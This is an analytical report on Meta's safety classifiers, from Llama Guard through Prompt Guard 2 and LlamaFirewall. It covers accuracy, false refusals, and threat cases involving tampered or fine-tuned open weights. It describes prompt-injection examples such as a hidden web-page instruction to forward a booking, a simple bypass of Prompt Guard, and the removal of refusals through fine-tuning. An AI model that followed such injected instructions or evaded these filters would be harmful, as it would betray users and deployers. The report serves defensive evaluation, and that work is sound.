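The first two columns, where Llama Guard is far ahead, are the least informative. The test examples came from the same pool as the training examples, and Meta's staff had labelled both under the policy that Llama Guard was trained to apply. The other services had their own policies. OpenAI's policy, for example, had no category for weapons, and its service scored 0.035 on Meta's weapons prompts, hardly better than guessing. Meta concedes on the download page that the comparisons are "not exactly apples-to-apples".

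The two outside tests are fairer to Llama Guard's competitors. OpenAI's test has 1,680 examples labelled under its own policy, and Llama Guard scored within 0.01 of OpenAI's service on it. ToxicChat has about 10,000 examples from real conversations between people and AI systems. None of the three classifiers had trained on it, and Llama Guard scored 0.038 higher than the next best. So in late 2023 a developer could download a filter that was about as good as the best-known commercial one, adjust it and run it privately. That was useful, but more modest than the first two columns suggest.

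Microsoft's Azure filter and GPT-4 don't produce probabilities, so Inan and colleagues compared them at fixed settings on Meta's test. GPT-4, given the policy as an instruction, caught 94.7% of the unsafe prompts, more than Llama Guard did, but only 71.7% of its flags were correct. On responses, Llama Guard caught more of the unsafe ones than GPT-4 did, and a larger share of its flags were correct. Azure's filter caught roughly half of the unsafe prompts and half of the unsafe responses.

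Both outside tests consist of prompts, so the only evidence that Llama Guard could judge responses came from Meta's own data. A deployer with a damaged chat model depends on that ability, because a plain harmful request may look the same as before and the change shows up in the answer. The tests also didn't involve anyone trying to get past the filter. Llama Guard accepts conversations of any number of turns, but Meta built its dataset from single exchanges, so the scores are little evidence of how well it catches harm that builds up over a long chat.

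### Swapping in another policy

A deployer can replace Meta's six categories without retraining the model. In zero-shot prompting, it writes its own category names into the input, ideally with descriptions. In few-shot prompting, it also adds two to four examples per category. Some of these should be safe messages that look unsafe, to show the model the boundary between safe and unsafe. For instance, a pharmacy could rewrite the rule on regulated substances and include a customer's question about the correct dose of a prescribed opioid as a safe example.

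Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on OpenAI's test with both companies' policies. It scored 0.837 with Meta's original policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding examples raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own service. The gains are small partly because the score was already high with Meta's policy, which forbids most of what OpenAI's does. The test therefore could not show how well Llama Guard would apply a really unfamiliar rule.

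Llama Guard did less well when it had to name the right category as well as detect a violation. OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, whereas Meta's policy combines them and had no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors. Including examples in the input narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This may not matter to a deployer that only wants to block messages, but one that sends self-harm cases to a helpline and threats to a security team needs the right category.

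Fine-tuning takes more resources. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and the plain Llama 2 model it came from on portions of ToxicChat. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match what plain Llama 2 achieved with all of it. Training on one policy had evidently taught it something general about moderation. Before fine-tuning, plain Llama 2 could not do the task and produced malformed answers.

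Because Llama Guard has open weights, anyone can also fine-tune it to label everything safe. Someone who has the weights and wants harmful output has little reason to do this, since leaving the filter out is easier. Fine-tuning is more of a concern for honest deployers, because training the model on a new policy might make it worse at applying the old one. Inan and colleagues did not report how their retrained versions performed on Meta's original test, so the size of this risk was unclear.

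### Stated limits, and Willison's complaint

Inan and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard's classifications depend on its training and that its training examples may not cover the whole policy. All of the fine-tuning data and most of Llama 2's original training text was in English, so they do not guarantee adequate performance in other languages. An airline with customers in Brazil therefore could not rely on Llama Guard to follow Meta's advice about filtering in every local language.

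They also warn that Llama Guard will continue any text it receives. Someone who uses it as a chatbot may get unethical or unsafe answers, because Meta never trained it to refuse. Outside contractors tested for this and found no risks beyond those of the Llama 2 base model, which was already public. Finally, they note that prompt injection against Llama Guard might "alter or bypass its intended use". Llama Guard receives its instructions and the conversation as a single text, so a message can include instructions to the filter.

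The day after the launch, Willison (2023) criticised Meta for saying almost nothing about prompt injection. He found the term only once in the material, in the Responsible Use Guide, with a definition he considered wrong. He doubted that CyberSecEval's two subjects, insecure code and help for attackers, mattered nearly as much. He guessed that Meta's researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix prompt injection.

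Willison missed one use of the term, in the Llama Guard paper. But that sentence is about attacks on Llama Guard itself and offers no defence, so it rather supports his complaint. Llama Guard was also poorly suited to detecting the attacks he had in mind. If a hotel's web page contained a hidden instruction for an airline's assistant to forward a booking, Llama Guard might well classify it as safe under all six categories. His ranking of the risks is easier to dispute, because prompt injection mattered most for assistants that read outside text and act on it. A deployer with a simple chatbot had more to gain from a content filter.

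Meta addressed prompt injection in 2024 with Prompt Guard, a separate and much simpler classifier. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation, the second version detects injected instructions and jailbreaks, and needs no written policy. Meta also added prompt injection tests to later editions of CyberSecEval, as *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes.

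## 2024 to 2025: Llama Guard 2 to 4, Prompt Guard and how well they work

Meta replaced the first Llama Guard within five months and had released three more generations by April 2025. In every generation, a language model reads a written policy and a conversation, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". Meta changed the underlying model, the list of harms, and the languages, images and tool calls that the filter covers. The table also includes Prompt Guard, which is a different kind of tool.

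| Release | Date | Built on | Weights | Harm categories | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 11 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 14 | Text in eight languages, tool calls |
| Prompt Guard | July 2024 | mDeBERTa | 86 million | None | Attempts to override instructions |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Autumn 2024 | Llama 3.2 | About 1 billion | 13 | Text, on small devices |
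| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Autumn 2024 | Llama 3.2 Vision | 11 billion | 13 | Text with one image |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | 14 | Text in eight languages, several images, tool calls |
| Prompt Guard 2 | April 2025 | mDeBERTa, DeBERTa | 86 or 22 million | None | Attempts to override instructions |

### Llama Guard 2 and Code Shield

Meta released Llama Guard 2 with Llama 3. It fine-tuned the filter from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and replaced its own six categories with a public list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta hoped a shared list would make filters easier to compare. The list covers fraud and hacking, two areas where Qi and colleagues had found Llama 2's refusals easy to damage.

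Meta adopted 11 of the 13 MLCommons hazards. It left out elections and defamation because judging them requires current facts and a way to check whether a statement is true. It advised developers to add another tool for those two hazards.

To train the new version, Meta relabelled the old training data under the new policy. To keep the classifier from memorising one policy, Meta also had Llama 2 70B rewrite the policy for some examples so that the correct verdict flipped.

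Meta mostly reports these models' accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On Meta's new test set, Llama Guard 2 scored 0.915 and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless messages. The original Llama Guard scored 0.665, which Meta attributes to the larger number of categories. Llama Guard 2 missed 4% of the responses that helped with violent crime, but 26% to 28% of those involving self-harm, sex crimes, child exploitation or indiscriminate weapons.

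Meta still encouraged deployers to adapt the filter to their own policies, and it published an example of a possible drawback. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails, an outside dataset with a stricter definition of unsafe content, raised its F1 score on that dataset from 0.736 to 0.852 but also raised the false positive rate from 5.9% to 10.1%.

Code Shield, which Meta released at the same time, looks for ordinary code with security holes. The AI Alliance describes it as a filter for code that a model has just written. It uses static analysis, checking the code against a set of rules without running it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Meta on 50 hand-labelled pieces of code per programming language. Code Shield found 79% of the insecure ones, and 96% of its warnings were correct.

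### Llama Guard 3

Meta released Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, according to its model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Meta restored elections and defamation to the policy, but warned that judging them may still require up-to-date knowledge and recommended a more complex system for users who care a lot about these categories.

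Meta also added its own category for code interpreter abuse. Many assistants can make tool calls, which are short pieces of text that make another program do something, such as search the web or run code. An attacker might ask for code that crashes the machine or escapes the restricted environment in which it runs. A filter trained only on conversations about crime and drugs would have little basis for recognising such requests.

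Meta collected more unsafe answers for the training data by prompting its models not to refuse hostile requests. It also gathered harmless requests that language models tend to refuse, to reduce false positives.

On Meta's English test, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the safe ones, about half of Llama Guard 2's 8.1%. In the other languages it caught 80.5% of the unsafe responses. It wrongly flagged tool calls more often. In the code interpreter test it flagged 12.5% of the harmless examples, far fewer than Llama Guard 2's 67% but probably still enough to make programmers look for a way to turn the filter off. It also flagged 17.4% of harmless search calls.

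### The cost in refused requests

The chat model refuses some requests by itself, so a classifier's scores alone don't show how a whole product behaves. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares Meta's 405-billion-weight model with and without Llama Guard 3. The table shows how adding the filter changed the violation rate and the false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that the system declines), relative to the model alone.

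| Language | Violations, output filter only | False refusals, output filter only | Violations, both filters | False refusals, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |
| Portuguese | −57% | +13% | −65% | +39% |
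| Spanish | −50% | +10% | −60% | +27% |
| Thai | −39% | +8% | −51% | +39% |

In English, the two filters together removed 86% of the violations but doubled the number of harmless requests the system refused. Protection was weaker in other languages. In Italian, more than half of the violations still got through.

The output filter offered a better trade-off. An English input filter on its own removed about as many violations (76%) but raised false refusals by 95%, compared with 25% for the output filter. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's card for a later version, explains that an input filter stops a suspicious question before the model can answer it safely, whereas an output filter blocks only unsafe answers.

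Whether it is better to filter inputs or outputs also seems to depend on the type of harm. For hate, the input filter removed 36% of the violations and the output filter 82%. For suicide and self-harm, the input filter removed 62% and the output filter 31%. But these percentages probably rest on very few cases, since the hate figures match 4 and 9 violations out of 11, and the self-harm figures match 8 and 4 out of 13.

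Meta gives absolute rates for one narrower subject, requests for help with cyberattacks, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the third edition of its cybersecurity tests. With its input and output filters both on, Llama Guard 3 cut the violation rate by 50.4% for the 405-billion-weight model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-weight one. The system then refused 10% of borderline but legitimate requests, up from almost none. With only the output filter on, it refused 2%.

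All of these tests used Meta's own models with their safety tuning intact, so they don't measure how much Llama Guard 3 would catch from a model if a deployer's fine-tuning had damaged that safety tuning.

### One million messages

In most products harmful messages are rare, and this makes a false positive rate of 4% much worse than it sounds. Suppose that an assistant sends 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and that Llama Guard 3 performs as it did on Meta's English test. It catches 931 of the harmful messages. It also flags 4% of the other 999,000, which comes to 39,960 harmless messages. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged message is really harmful is

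$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.931 \times 0.001}{0.931 \times 0.001 + 0.040 \times 0.999} \approx 0.023$$

Only about one flag in 44 is correct. Checking the flags by hand at one a minute would take about 680 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

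As with the first Llama Guard, the false positive rate is probably lower on ordinary traffic than on Meta's test. But even at 0.4%, a tenth of Meta's figure, the filter would flag 3,996 harmless messages, and four out of five flags would be wrong.

A deployer can reduce the number of harmless messages blocked by raising the threshold, running only the output filter, or switching off categories that cause trouble, an option Meta recommends in the Llama 3 paper. It can also log the flags without blocking anything, or drop the filter. Each of these lets more harmful messages through. Meta doesn't report Llama Guard 3's recall at very low false positive rates, so a deployer would have to measure how many more harmful messages get through.

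Deployers have an incentive to loosen the filter. Nearly 40,000 people have an obvious reason to complain about a blocked message, and some of them complain to the company, but few of the people whom the 931 blocked messages might have harmed will ever know about those messages. This argument doesn't show how many deployers actually loosen their filters in response.

### Prompt Guard

Llama Guard is meant to detect harmful content, while Prompt Guard, which Meta also released in July 2024, is meant to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, whatever their purpose. For example, Llama Guard should flag a plain request for a phishing message. Prompt Guard should flag a message that tells the assistant to disregard its system prompt and write a poem, even though the message is harmless.

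Meta fine-tuned Prompt Guard from mDeBERTa, a small multilingual model from Microsoft that reads a passage and scores it under a fixed set of labels instead of writing text. Its advertised size is 86 million weights, roughly a hundredth of Llama Guard 3. (The file that Meta distributes holds about 279 million, and the difference is presumably the model's large vocabulary table.)

The first version of Prompt Guard labeled text as benign, jailbreak or injection. Meta's model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, defines a jailbreak as text that explicitly tries to override the system prompt or the model's training. It defines an injection as any command that seems out of place, such as a line on a web page asking AI systems to recommend one product over all others. Meta suggested checking users' messages only for jailbreaks, since users are supposed to give an assistant instructions. Web pages and other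 outside text normally contain no instructions to an AI system, so Meta suggested checking them for both jailbreaks and injections.

Prompt Guard processes at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Parallel scanning is quick, but each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless documents that are ten segments long.

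In the Llama 3 paper, Meta reports that Prompt Guard caught 99.9% of jailbreaks from the same source as its training data, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. On English jailbreaks from other sources, it caught 97.5% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. It caught 71.4% of the injections that testers hid in outside text. Meta concluded that the model generalised well.

Later that month, researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence found that a trivial change to the text cut Prompt Guard's detection rate on 450 malicious prompts from 100% to 0.2%, according to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. Meta acknowledged the flaw and was reportedly working on a fix. Its documented fix, a modified tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), came nine months later in Prompt Guard 2. Meta published no score for the new version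 on the 450 prompts.

### Versions for phones and images

In autumn 2024 Meta made two smaller versions of Llama Guard 3. *Llama-Guard-3-1B* has 13 categories, omitting the one for code interpreters. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) then compressed a model of that size from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes, small enough for a phone.

Meta's researchers first deleted the layers and neurons that contributed least, then stored most of the remaining weights with 4 bits each instead of 16. Because the filter outputs very few words, they also cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to 20, mainly "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. Finally, they trained the small model to imitate the verdicts of the full-size Llama Guard 3. The small model ran on an ordinary Android phone and began its answer within two and a half seconds.

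In English, the compressed model had an F1 score of 0.904, compared with 0.939 for the full-size version, but its false positive rate was twice as high, at 8.4%. In German, its false positive rate was 13.5%, compared with 3.2% for the full-size version. Fedorov and colleagues recommend the larger model wherever a developer has the resources to run it.

Llama Guard 3 Vision checks conversations that include an image. Meta built it from the 11-billion-weight Llama 3.2 vision model, with one image per prompt (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*). Some training labels came from people and others from Llama 3.1 405B. The model treats identifying a real person in a photo as a privacy violation, even if the name is wrong.

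Llama Guard 3 Vision was much better at classifying responses than prompts, catching 91.6% of unsafe responses but only 62.3% of unsafe prompts. Chi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects. Whether the question is safe depends on which object the person means, which the prompt doesn't specify but the response usually makes clear.

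Harmful responses were also harder to disguise than harmful prompts. When Chi and colleagues attacked their own filter, the share of harmful prompts it passed as safe rose from 21% to as much as 82%, while the share of harmful responses rose from 6% to 27%. They recommend checking both prompts and responses, and note that researchers consider a completely robust model impossible for now.

The licence terms in Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* don't grant the usual rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there, although Europeans may use products that contain the model.

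### Llama Guard 4

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, combining the text and image filters in one model with 12 billion parameters. The model was adapted from Llama 4 Scout. In many of Scout's layers, one shared block processes every token, and a router also sends each token to one or more of sixteen specialist blocks. Meta removed the routers and specialist blocks, kept the shared blocks, and trained the remaining model as a safety classifier.

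Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents the new model as a replacement for both the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and the vision version. It accepts several images at once and runs on a single GPU. Meta optimised it for English when a prompt includes an image, and it doesn't support AI-generated images, which is a limitation in a filter for AI products.

The published scores look poor. On Meta's English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. It caught 43% in seven other languages and 41% with a single image. Meta still concludes that it matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3 overall, because the older models did no better on the same test. Going by the differences listed in the model card, Llama Guard 3 caught 65% of unsafe English responses and wrongly flagged 14% of safe ones.

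Yet Llama Guard 3's card gives 93% and 4% for English responses. The vision version dropped even further, from catching 92% of unsafe responses to 31%. The test must have changed, since the models were the same. Meta now gave every category equal weight, which makes rare and difficult harms count for more and may explain part of the drop. The new examples may also have been harder, but NVIDIA lists the details of the test data as undisclosed.

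Llama Guard 2's false positive rate had also risen, though less sharply, from 4.0% on its own test to 8.1% on its successor's. Deployers should therefore be careful with any single accuracy figure for these models. At the rates on Llama Guard 4's card, if an assistant sent a million messages and 1,000 were harmful, the model would catch 690 of the harmful ones and flag 109,890 harmless ones.

### Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall

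Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in the same month and dropped the separate injection label. In *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta writes that it had found this objective "too broad to be useful." Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the first version produced too many false positives because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. For example, "Send this to my colleague" is a normal request when it comes from a user but a possible attack when it appears on a web page. The first version also applied the label to text that wasn't an injection, including, according to SC Media, a plain question about how to make a bomb.

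Prompt Guard 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious. Text counts as malicious if it is an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, even if the attempt is harmless or unlikely to work. This narrower definition leaves out some attacks. For example, the hidden line on the hotel's web page may well pass as benign if it is worded as a polite request for the booking details and doesn't mention earlier instructions.

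Meta tested both versions on a private set of prompts that it had not used for training. The first version had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.987, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 98.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. But when Meta set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the first version caught just 21.2% of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% at the same false positive rate.

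Meta credits the improvement to a change in training that penalises the model for becoming overconfident about harmless training examples. The comparison also somewhat favours the new version, because the test covers explicit jailbreak techniques and the old version was trained for a broader task. The gap was much smaller on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection against agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. Meta adjusted each detector until it reduced the agents' performance by 3%. At that setting, the first version stopped 67.6% of attacks and the second stopped 81.2%, while the best of three competitors stopped 22.2%.

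A smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million weights, takes about 19 milliseconds per check, compared with 92 for the larger version. It caught 88.7% of the attacks in Meta's English test. It is noticeably weaker in other languages because Microsoft never made a multilingual edition of the model it is built on.

LlamaFirewall, also from April 2025, bundles Prompt Guard 2 and Code Shield with an experimental filter called AlignmentCheck. This filter is a large language model that compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. If a travel assistant starts to summarise the user's chat history for a stranger's website, AlignmentCheck should detect this, even if the instruction that caused it looked harmless. It can catch some attacks that Prompt Guard 2 no longer targets, but it is much slower and costs more to run.

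Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck together on recordings of ten models at work in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without a filter, 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 alone and 1.75% with both. Using both filters also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks that would have succeeded. The recordings contained only one type of attack, and none of the attacks were designed to evade LlamaFirewall.

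### Outside tests

Most of these figures come from Meta, many from private test sets. *Poly-Guard* (2025), an outside evaluation, covers every generation of Llama Guard with tests based on written safety policies from different fields, including law. The models appear to have flagged the following shares of one set of harmless legal examples.

| Model | Harmless legal examples flagged |
|---|---|
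| Llama Guard | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 62.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 87.5% |
| Azure's content filter | 0% |

The sample is small, probably five or ten examples per category, judging by scores that move in steps of a tenth or a fifth. But a policy change plausibly explains the jump after the first Llama Guard. From the second version on, Meta's policy prohibits specialised advice, including legal advice, and the original policy had no such rule. A filter that follows the newer policy closely will flag a lot of ordinary legal text, so a law firm would have to remove or rewrite that category before using the model. A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the filter is good, because a filter that never flags anything also scores zero.

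Newer competitors use far more training data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason at length before they answer, compares all four generations of Llama Guard with other safeguard models. It lists about 14,000 training examples for the first Llama Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model that also explains its verdicts and has a version with only 0.6 billion weights. *TRACE* classifies every Llama Guard as lacking support for custom risk categories, but Meta's instructions for Llama Guard 4 explain how to write them.

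### Uptake

Llama Guard 3 is still in use despite the release of Llama Guard 4. *UniGuard*, an October 2026 paper about a new safeguard model, uses it as one of several baselines that it describes as widely used. Mozilla.ai's filtering library supports the 1-billion and 8-billion-weight versions, according to the company's *Llama Guard* page. Mozilla.ai deliberately left out Llama Guard 4 because its image-processing software makes it a different kind of model to support. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, according to Chennabasappa and colleagues.

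Hugging Face, the main site for open models, counts how often people and programs downloaded each model in the past month, which gives a rough idea of the scale of use. Llama Guard 2 had 5,880 downloads in the month to early June 2026. The first Prompt Guard had 4,494,080 in the month to early September 2026, more than two years after its release.

These numbers don't show how many people use the filters. A server that fetches the model every time it starts can account for thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads it once and runs it for a year adds only one. The numbers also don't show whether the software blocks what the model flags. Still, the Prompt Guard figure is striking because it is for the old version, and Meta tells developers to migrate in *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for the new one.

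## Meta's case for system-level safety, and which attackers it covers

Meta publishes the filters but lets deployers decide whether to run them, and it defended this arrangement repeatedly in 2024. The longest defence is a 48-page comment that Meta (2024) sent in March to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was preparing a report to the president on models with public weights. Parts of the same argument appear in the material released with Llama 3 in April and Llama 3.1 in July. The argument has six premises, though Meta didn't set them out step by step.

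1. Some protections work only if the company that trains the model applies them, and others only if a developer builds them into a particular application. In *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) gives this as a reason for its "system-centric approach".
2. The right limits depend on the product. In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta explains that it tunes the model against a standard set of harms and then puts developers "in the driver seat" to set their own policy. Meta's *Developer Use Guide*, which replaced the Responsible Use Guide, adds that industries and regions have different laws and standards.
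3. A model therefore needs a system around it. The card tells developers to add safeguards as required and to test each application in context.
4. Secrecy is not a dependable safeguard. Closed weights can leak or be stolen, Meta told the NTIA, and then only the original developer knows enough about the model to limit the harm.
5. Openness has benefits, including for safety, because outsiders find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a letter of July 2024 that open source would also stop power from concentrating in a few companies, as Fortune (2025) later recalled.
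6. The harm that counts is marginal risk, meaning whatever an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology.

Meta concluded that policy should focus on the responsible deployment of all models, whether or not their weights are public.

Premises 1 to 3 justify Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, and they apply to people who build products. For people who download the weights without building a product, Meta has to rely on the claims that secrecy would fail anyway and that the added harm is small.

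In most of these texts, the attacker is a customer of the developer who builds on Meta's model. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the July post on safety in Llama 3.1, Meta promises to help developers protect themselves against "adversarial users". The model card lists the same aim and a vaguer one, protecting the community from misuse. Both documents present the developer as Meta's ally.

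In its comment to the NTIA, Meta did discuss people who alter a model, writing that "a sophisticated and resourced developer" might use the released code to remove the guardrails, or might change the weights to make a model more biased. That description of the attacker was already out of date, because five months earlier Lermen and colleagues had removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200. The footnote to Meta's passage cites two news articles about jailbreaks, which do not change the weights.

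Meta was more candid about what happens after a release. It acknowledged that a developer can't patch an open model like ordinary software, and that a determined and capable actor could defeat every method it knew of for regaining control of public weights. It therefore planned to assess models before release, learn from outside researchers afterwards, and improve both its later models and tools such as Purple Llama. Those tools have no effect on a copy of a model if the person running it chooses not to use them.

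Meta also withheld some weights, so it sometimes treated their release as the decision that mattered. It gave a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, an audio model that people might use to impersonate someone's voice, but published only a demonstration and a paper. It also did not open-source a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The strongest independent support for Meta's position is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published in the same month as Meta's NTIA comment. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in it that most questions about misuse have no answer until someone specifies where and how a model is used.

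Their main example is phishing. A typical phishing email tells the recipient about an urgent deadline and asks them to click on a link. The email itself could be an ordinary reminder from a colleague. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

Biological attacks pose the same problem. Somebody planning one would mostly ask general questions about biology, so a model that never helped such a person would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Similarly, a propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading posts were about fifty times as influential as false ones in making people hesitant about vaccines.

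They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful regardless of intent. They also see some use in safety tuning.

This supports Meta's claim that safety shouldn't be judged by weights alone, but it supports Meta's filters much less. An email scanner is outside any AI product, so it works the same way whether the sender used a filtered chatbot, a tampered model or no model at all. Llama Guard, by contrast, reads the same conversation as the chat model, so if the model can't distinguish a phishing email from a reminder, Llama Guard probably can't either. A deployer's written policy adds some context, since an airline's assistant has no reason to write messages from a bank, but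 the policy can't show what a user plans to do with an innocent-looking email.

Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the developer of a closed model can look back over an account's queries, an advantage that Meta's premises leave out. They think this is far easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. They add that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

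*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. That seems right, and the choice depends heavily on who can remove each safeguard.

### Four cases

Suppose a model receives $N$ harmful requests and answers a share $a$ of them. An output filter catches a share $c$ of those answers, and $q$ is 1 if the filter runs and 0 if it doesn't. The number of harmful answers that get through is

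$$H = N a (1 - qc)$$

To illustrate, let $N$ be 1,000. Suppose a model with its safety tuning intact answers 30 of the requests, a tampered one answers 900, and the filter catches 80% of the answers.

| Case | Who can switch the filter off | Answers that get through, filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside user attacks an honest product | The deployer | 6 | 30 |
| An honest deployer's own fine-tuning has weakened the refusals | The deployer | 180 | 900 |
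| A customer fine-tunes the model through a hosted service | The service provider | 180 | 900 |
| A weight-holder runs a tampered copy on private hardware | The weight-holder | 180 | 900 |

The filter removes the same share of harmful answers from either model, but it doesn't make up for lost safety tuning. The tampered model with the filter still gives six times as many harmful answers as the intact model without it. The filter would have to block 96.7% of the tampered model's harmful answers to reduce them to 30, the intact model's total without a filter. It would have to block 99.3% to reduce them to 6, the intact model's total with the filter.

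The catch rate may also be different for a tampered model. The harmful requests that an intact model answers tend to be disguised or borderline. A model without refusals also answers openly harmful requests, and those answers should be easier to recognise, so the catch rate could be higher. But it could also be lower, because Meta trained its filters largely on the output of its own models, and a heavily fine-tuned model may write differently. Of the 900 answers, 45 would get through at a catch rate of 95%, and 360 at a rate of 60%. Meta's published system tests used its own models with their tuning intact, so they don't show which rate is closer to the true one for a tampered model.

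Meta's argument fits best when the attacker is **an outside user**, because the airline controls the filter and wants it on. If something gets past both the model's refusals and the filter, the airline can still check its logs and close the user's account.

The 6 in the table overstates the protection against users who keep trying. If every attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 45% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Without the filter, the chance is 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user can learn from failures, but 100 suspicious messages are also easier to notice than one. In the NTIA comment, Meta conceded a similar point about closed models, writing that filtering prompts for attempts to extract personal information was not yet resilient to repeated attacks or jailbreaks.

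**An honest deployer**, such as the airline, can switch off its own filter but has no wish to help scammers. Without the filter, it would have only its usage records and whatever refusals survived the fine-tuning. The 900 in the table is also too high for a model whose refusals were weakened by accident, since the comparable figure in Qi and colleagues' experiment with everyday instructions was about 16%. A model that answered 160 of the 1,000 requests would get 32 answers past the filter, almost the same as an intact model with no filter.

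This is a success for system-level safety, provided the filter is running. Meta makes that more likely by including the safeguards by default in its reference implementations, the sample programs that developers can copy. A company that writes its own software instead has to decide to add a filter, and it may see little need for one if it doesn't know that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

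**A customer of a hosted service** uploads training examples to a cloud company, which fine-tunes the model and runs it. The customer sends requests to the fine-tuned model but never receives its weights. A hostile customer may damage the model's refusals but can't switch off the provider's filter, which blocks 720 of the 900 answers. The provider can also monitor the account. Meta writes in the July post that it works with Amazon's cloud division, NVIDIA, Databricks and others to supply safety tools along with Llama. It doesn't say whether these companies' customers may turn those tools off.

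The provider can also run a safeguard model over the customer's file before training starts, and reject the examples it flags or the whole job. This is possible because a training example is usually a request paired with the desired response, the same kind of pair that Llama Guard labels.

A filter's errors matter more when it screens training data than when it screens a chat. Missing a harmful answer in a chat lets through only that answer, but missing harmful training examples can change how the model responds to every later request. Yang and colleagues needed only a hundred examples to undo a model's refusals. False alarms are also a problem. At the 4% false positive rate that Meta measured for Llama Guard 3, the filter would flag 400 examples if a company uploaded 10,000 harmless ones.

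Screening training data probably gives only partial protection. Cleaning LLaVA's training data did not fully restore its safety, and a filter would have found little to remove from the everyday instructions that weakened Llama 2's safety. Customers can also evade screening, and OpenAI's checks did not stop Qi and colleagues' experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider that screens training data still needs an output filter, because it may catch bad answers whatever caused them.

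Unlike a closed model, Llama can be downloaded, so a customer who dislikes a hosted service's checks can fine-tune the same model elsewhere. The service's safeguards only stop people who lack the hardware, skill or patience to do that.

If someone who holds the weights leaves the filter out, $q$ is 0 and the catch rate drops out of the formula. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 99% would cut the number of harmful answers in the hosted case from 180 to 9, but the number on private hardware would still be 900.

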